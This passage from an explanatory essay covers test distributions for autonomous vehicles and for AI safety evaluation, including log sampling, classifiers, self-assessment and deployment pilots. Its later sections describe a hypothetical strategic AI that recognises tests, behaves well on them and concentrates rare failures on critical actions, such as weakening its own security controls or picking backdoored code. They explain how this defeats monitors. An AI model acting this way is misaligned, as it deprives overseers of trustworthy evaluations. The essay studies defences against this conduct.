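Later work from the same group makes the simulated traffic more realistic and separates two purposes of testing. *TeraSim* (2025) presents a simulator that makes crashes more frequent while keeping the estimated crash rate unbiased. It argues that testers can't estimate a crash rate from a fixed list of scenarios, because the list doesn't reflect how often each situation occurs on the road. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses this simulator to model traffic at Mcity, one of the two test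 tracks.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose that an independent tester run two tests with different distributions (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, 2026). The first resembles a driver's licence test and checks basic skills, such as reacting when another car cuts in. The gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds define each cut-in. The tester grades cases by how hard the car would have to brake and skips those that are trivial or impossible.

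Among the remaining cases, harder ones get more tests. This is because the method assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, but over a smaller range when the case is hard. A car that passes every test gets a certificate with a stated level of confidence. That confidence depends on the assumption about similar cases, which may be wrong for a neural network that fails on one odd combination of gap and speed.

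The second test uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate and to find failures that nobody had listed. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes, so Liu and colleagues make simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle. They adjust the frequency of these errors until the mix of crash types matches real statistics.

Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that more than 90% of driverless-car crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They take this as a reason not to test only rare edge cases. Such testing would miss most crashes, even though unusual driving can be more dangerous per mile. For example, if 99% of driving is ordinary and accounts for 90% of crashes, the unusual 1% is about 11 times as dangerous per mile.

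*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) starts from real crashes in a Chinese database and searches for variations that endanger a car running Baidu's Apollo software. The search found 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than random testing did. This is useful for fixing the software, but like a fixed list of scenarios, it doesn't provide a crash rate.

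### Choosing which conversations to grade

In a driving simulation, the tester can calculate the ratio P(x)/Q(x) because they know the probability of every move. Nobody knows the probability that a user will type a particular message to a chatbot, but a company with logs doesn't need to know it. The company can set the probability of selecting each logged conversation for grading. A failure in a conversation that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection then counts as 50 failures in the logs.

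The company still needs a quick way to guess which conversations are worth grading. OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), a 2026 method, combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data for safety evaluation. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and a *logistic classifier* is a simple formula that turns such a list into a probability. The natural way to combine them, as the name suggests, is a loop in which a reasoning model grades some conversations, the classifier learns from the grades and scores the rest, and the reasoning model reads the highest-scoring ones next.

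Suppose a company has 10 million conversations, 100 of which contain a serious failure, and can grade only 100,000. A random sample of that size would contain about one failure. If a classifier's top 100,000 conversations include 80 of the failures, grading those instead would find all 80.

That leaves no tests for the other 9.9 million conversations, so the company can't say how many failures the classifier missed. If it grades 90,000 from the top group and 10,000 at random from the rest, it still finds about 72 failures in the top group, but almost certainly none in the rest. By the rule of three, the rest could still contain up to about 3,000 failures. A good classifier therefore makes failures much easier to find but provides hardly any evidence that few remain.

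Anthropic has the model itself select conversations for review. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask Claude after each response to briefly assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. With Claude Fable 5, this flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated high priority, and 1% of harmless ones. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is high priority, about 1 in 107 flagged conversations would be. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The 94% figure can't account for harm that the stronger classifier overlooks.

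Users' responses can also guide the selection. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) uses reasoning models to detect and diagnose a model's mistakes from how users respond. This can find kinds of failure that nobody thought to list, but it favours those that users notice and can miss others, such as made-up facts that users believe.

Both methods need logs of the new model in use, and some failures appear only during that use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new failures that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it learned. Such limited use samples a distribution that no old log contains, while few people are exposed to the model.

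### Failures placed where tests don't look

All these methods treat the failure set as fixed before the tester chooses which inputs to test. A model that could predict where it would be tested could behave well there and fail only elsewhere. UK AISI's alignment team considers this the worst case for safety. The team hopes to prove that, with enough good training, a system will be honest. Such proofs usually guarantee success in all but a small fraction ε of cases. Standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as randomly distributed, but a sufficiently advanced model might control where they occur.

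Suppose a system takes 10 million actions a day, 10 of which are critical, such as approving a change to its own security controls. With an error rate ε of 1 in a million, it makes about 10 errors a day. If these fall at random, it will get a critical action wrong about once in 270 years. If the system can choose where they fall, it can get all 10 critical actions wrong every day with the same error rate.

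The mixture bound explains why the low error rate offers no protection here. Only one in a million actions is critical, so the bound on the failure rate for critical actions is ε divided by one in a million, which is 100%. Making them 10% of the tests would give a useful bound, as long as the tester can identify them and the model can't tell a tested action from a real one. The second condition is hardest to meet for the actions that matter most, because a tester usually can't make their stakes real.

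The mixture bound holds for every failure set, including one that a model has chosen with full knowledge of the tester's plan. If half the tests are fresh draws from real use and look just like it, a model that fails often in real use can pass them all only by luck. The draws have to be fresh because a model could have learned to behave on inputs it saw in training. They also have to match real use in every detail the model can observe, including the date. Deployment simulation comes close to this for chat.

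But a model's failures can still be too rare for sampling to catch reliably. If it misbehaves on 1 message in 100 million, a test on 50,000 messages sampled at random from real use has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing it. On a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, the model would misbehave about 25 times a day, and it could select the 25 occasions when this would do the most damage.

Methods that predict where failures are likely give less protection, because a strategic model can fail where failure is predicted to be unlikely. A classifier trained on the mistakes of earlier models would give those conversations low scores, so the tester would have to rely on the tests drawn at random. Self-assessment has a more direct weakness when used to catch the model's own misbehaviour, because the model would be judging itself. Investigator agents and the tail forecasts of Jones and colleagues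 both rely on near misses, which a model that controls its failures may not produce.

Uniformly random prompts are probably the weakest test, because a model can recognize a string of random tokens as something no user would send. Simplicity-weighted sampling looks much stronger in theory, because Li and Vitányi's theorem shows that the first failure at each length receives a fixed share of the weight, wherever the failures are. But a sampler that has to finish can't exploit this guarantee if the model fails only on a string that it can recognize solely by its hash.

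#### Limiting what a rare failure can do

UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, warns that arguments based on average behaviour don't give high assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. The problems include how to find such states more effectively and whether developers could restrict what a system does in the remaining fraction ε of cases.

The alignment team proposes averaging over a large number of outputs, so that no single response determines what happens. It also proposes *unexploitable search*, which would force a model to choose at random among good solutions. Suppose 1,000 programs would all do a job, and one of them contains a hidden security hole. A model could deliberately pick that program every time, while a random choice would pick it 1 time in 1,000. Randomizing would make the failure a matter of chance, so ordinary sampling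 could measure how often it occurs. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make a model randomize like this, and UK AISI lists it as an open problem. Even if it worked, it would not be enough for a system where 1 failure in 1,000 is a catastrophe.

### Matching the distribution to the purpose

These are reasonable choices for four common purposes, with the assumption that each one depends on:

| Purpose | Where to draw the tests | What has to be true |
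|---|---|---|
| Estimating how often a failure happens | Recent real use, with importance sampling if the failure is rare | Future use resembles the logs, and the sampling reaches every part of the failure set |
| Finding new kinds of failure | A mixture of real conversations, adversarial search and limited early use | The grader can recognize a failure that nobody has described |
| Bounding rare harm | A mixture with a fixed share for each high-stakes situation, plus tail forecasts | The tester can list and reproduce those situations, and for the forecasts, failures have near misses |
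| Ruling out hidden triggers | No feasible input distribution is enough, so the tester also has to inspect the model or limit what it can do | The inspection can detect the trigger's mechanism, or the limits hold even when the trigger works |
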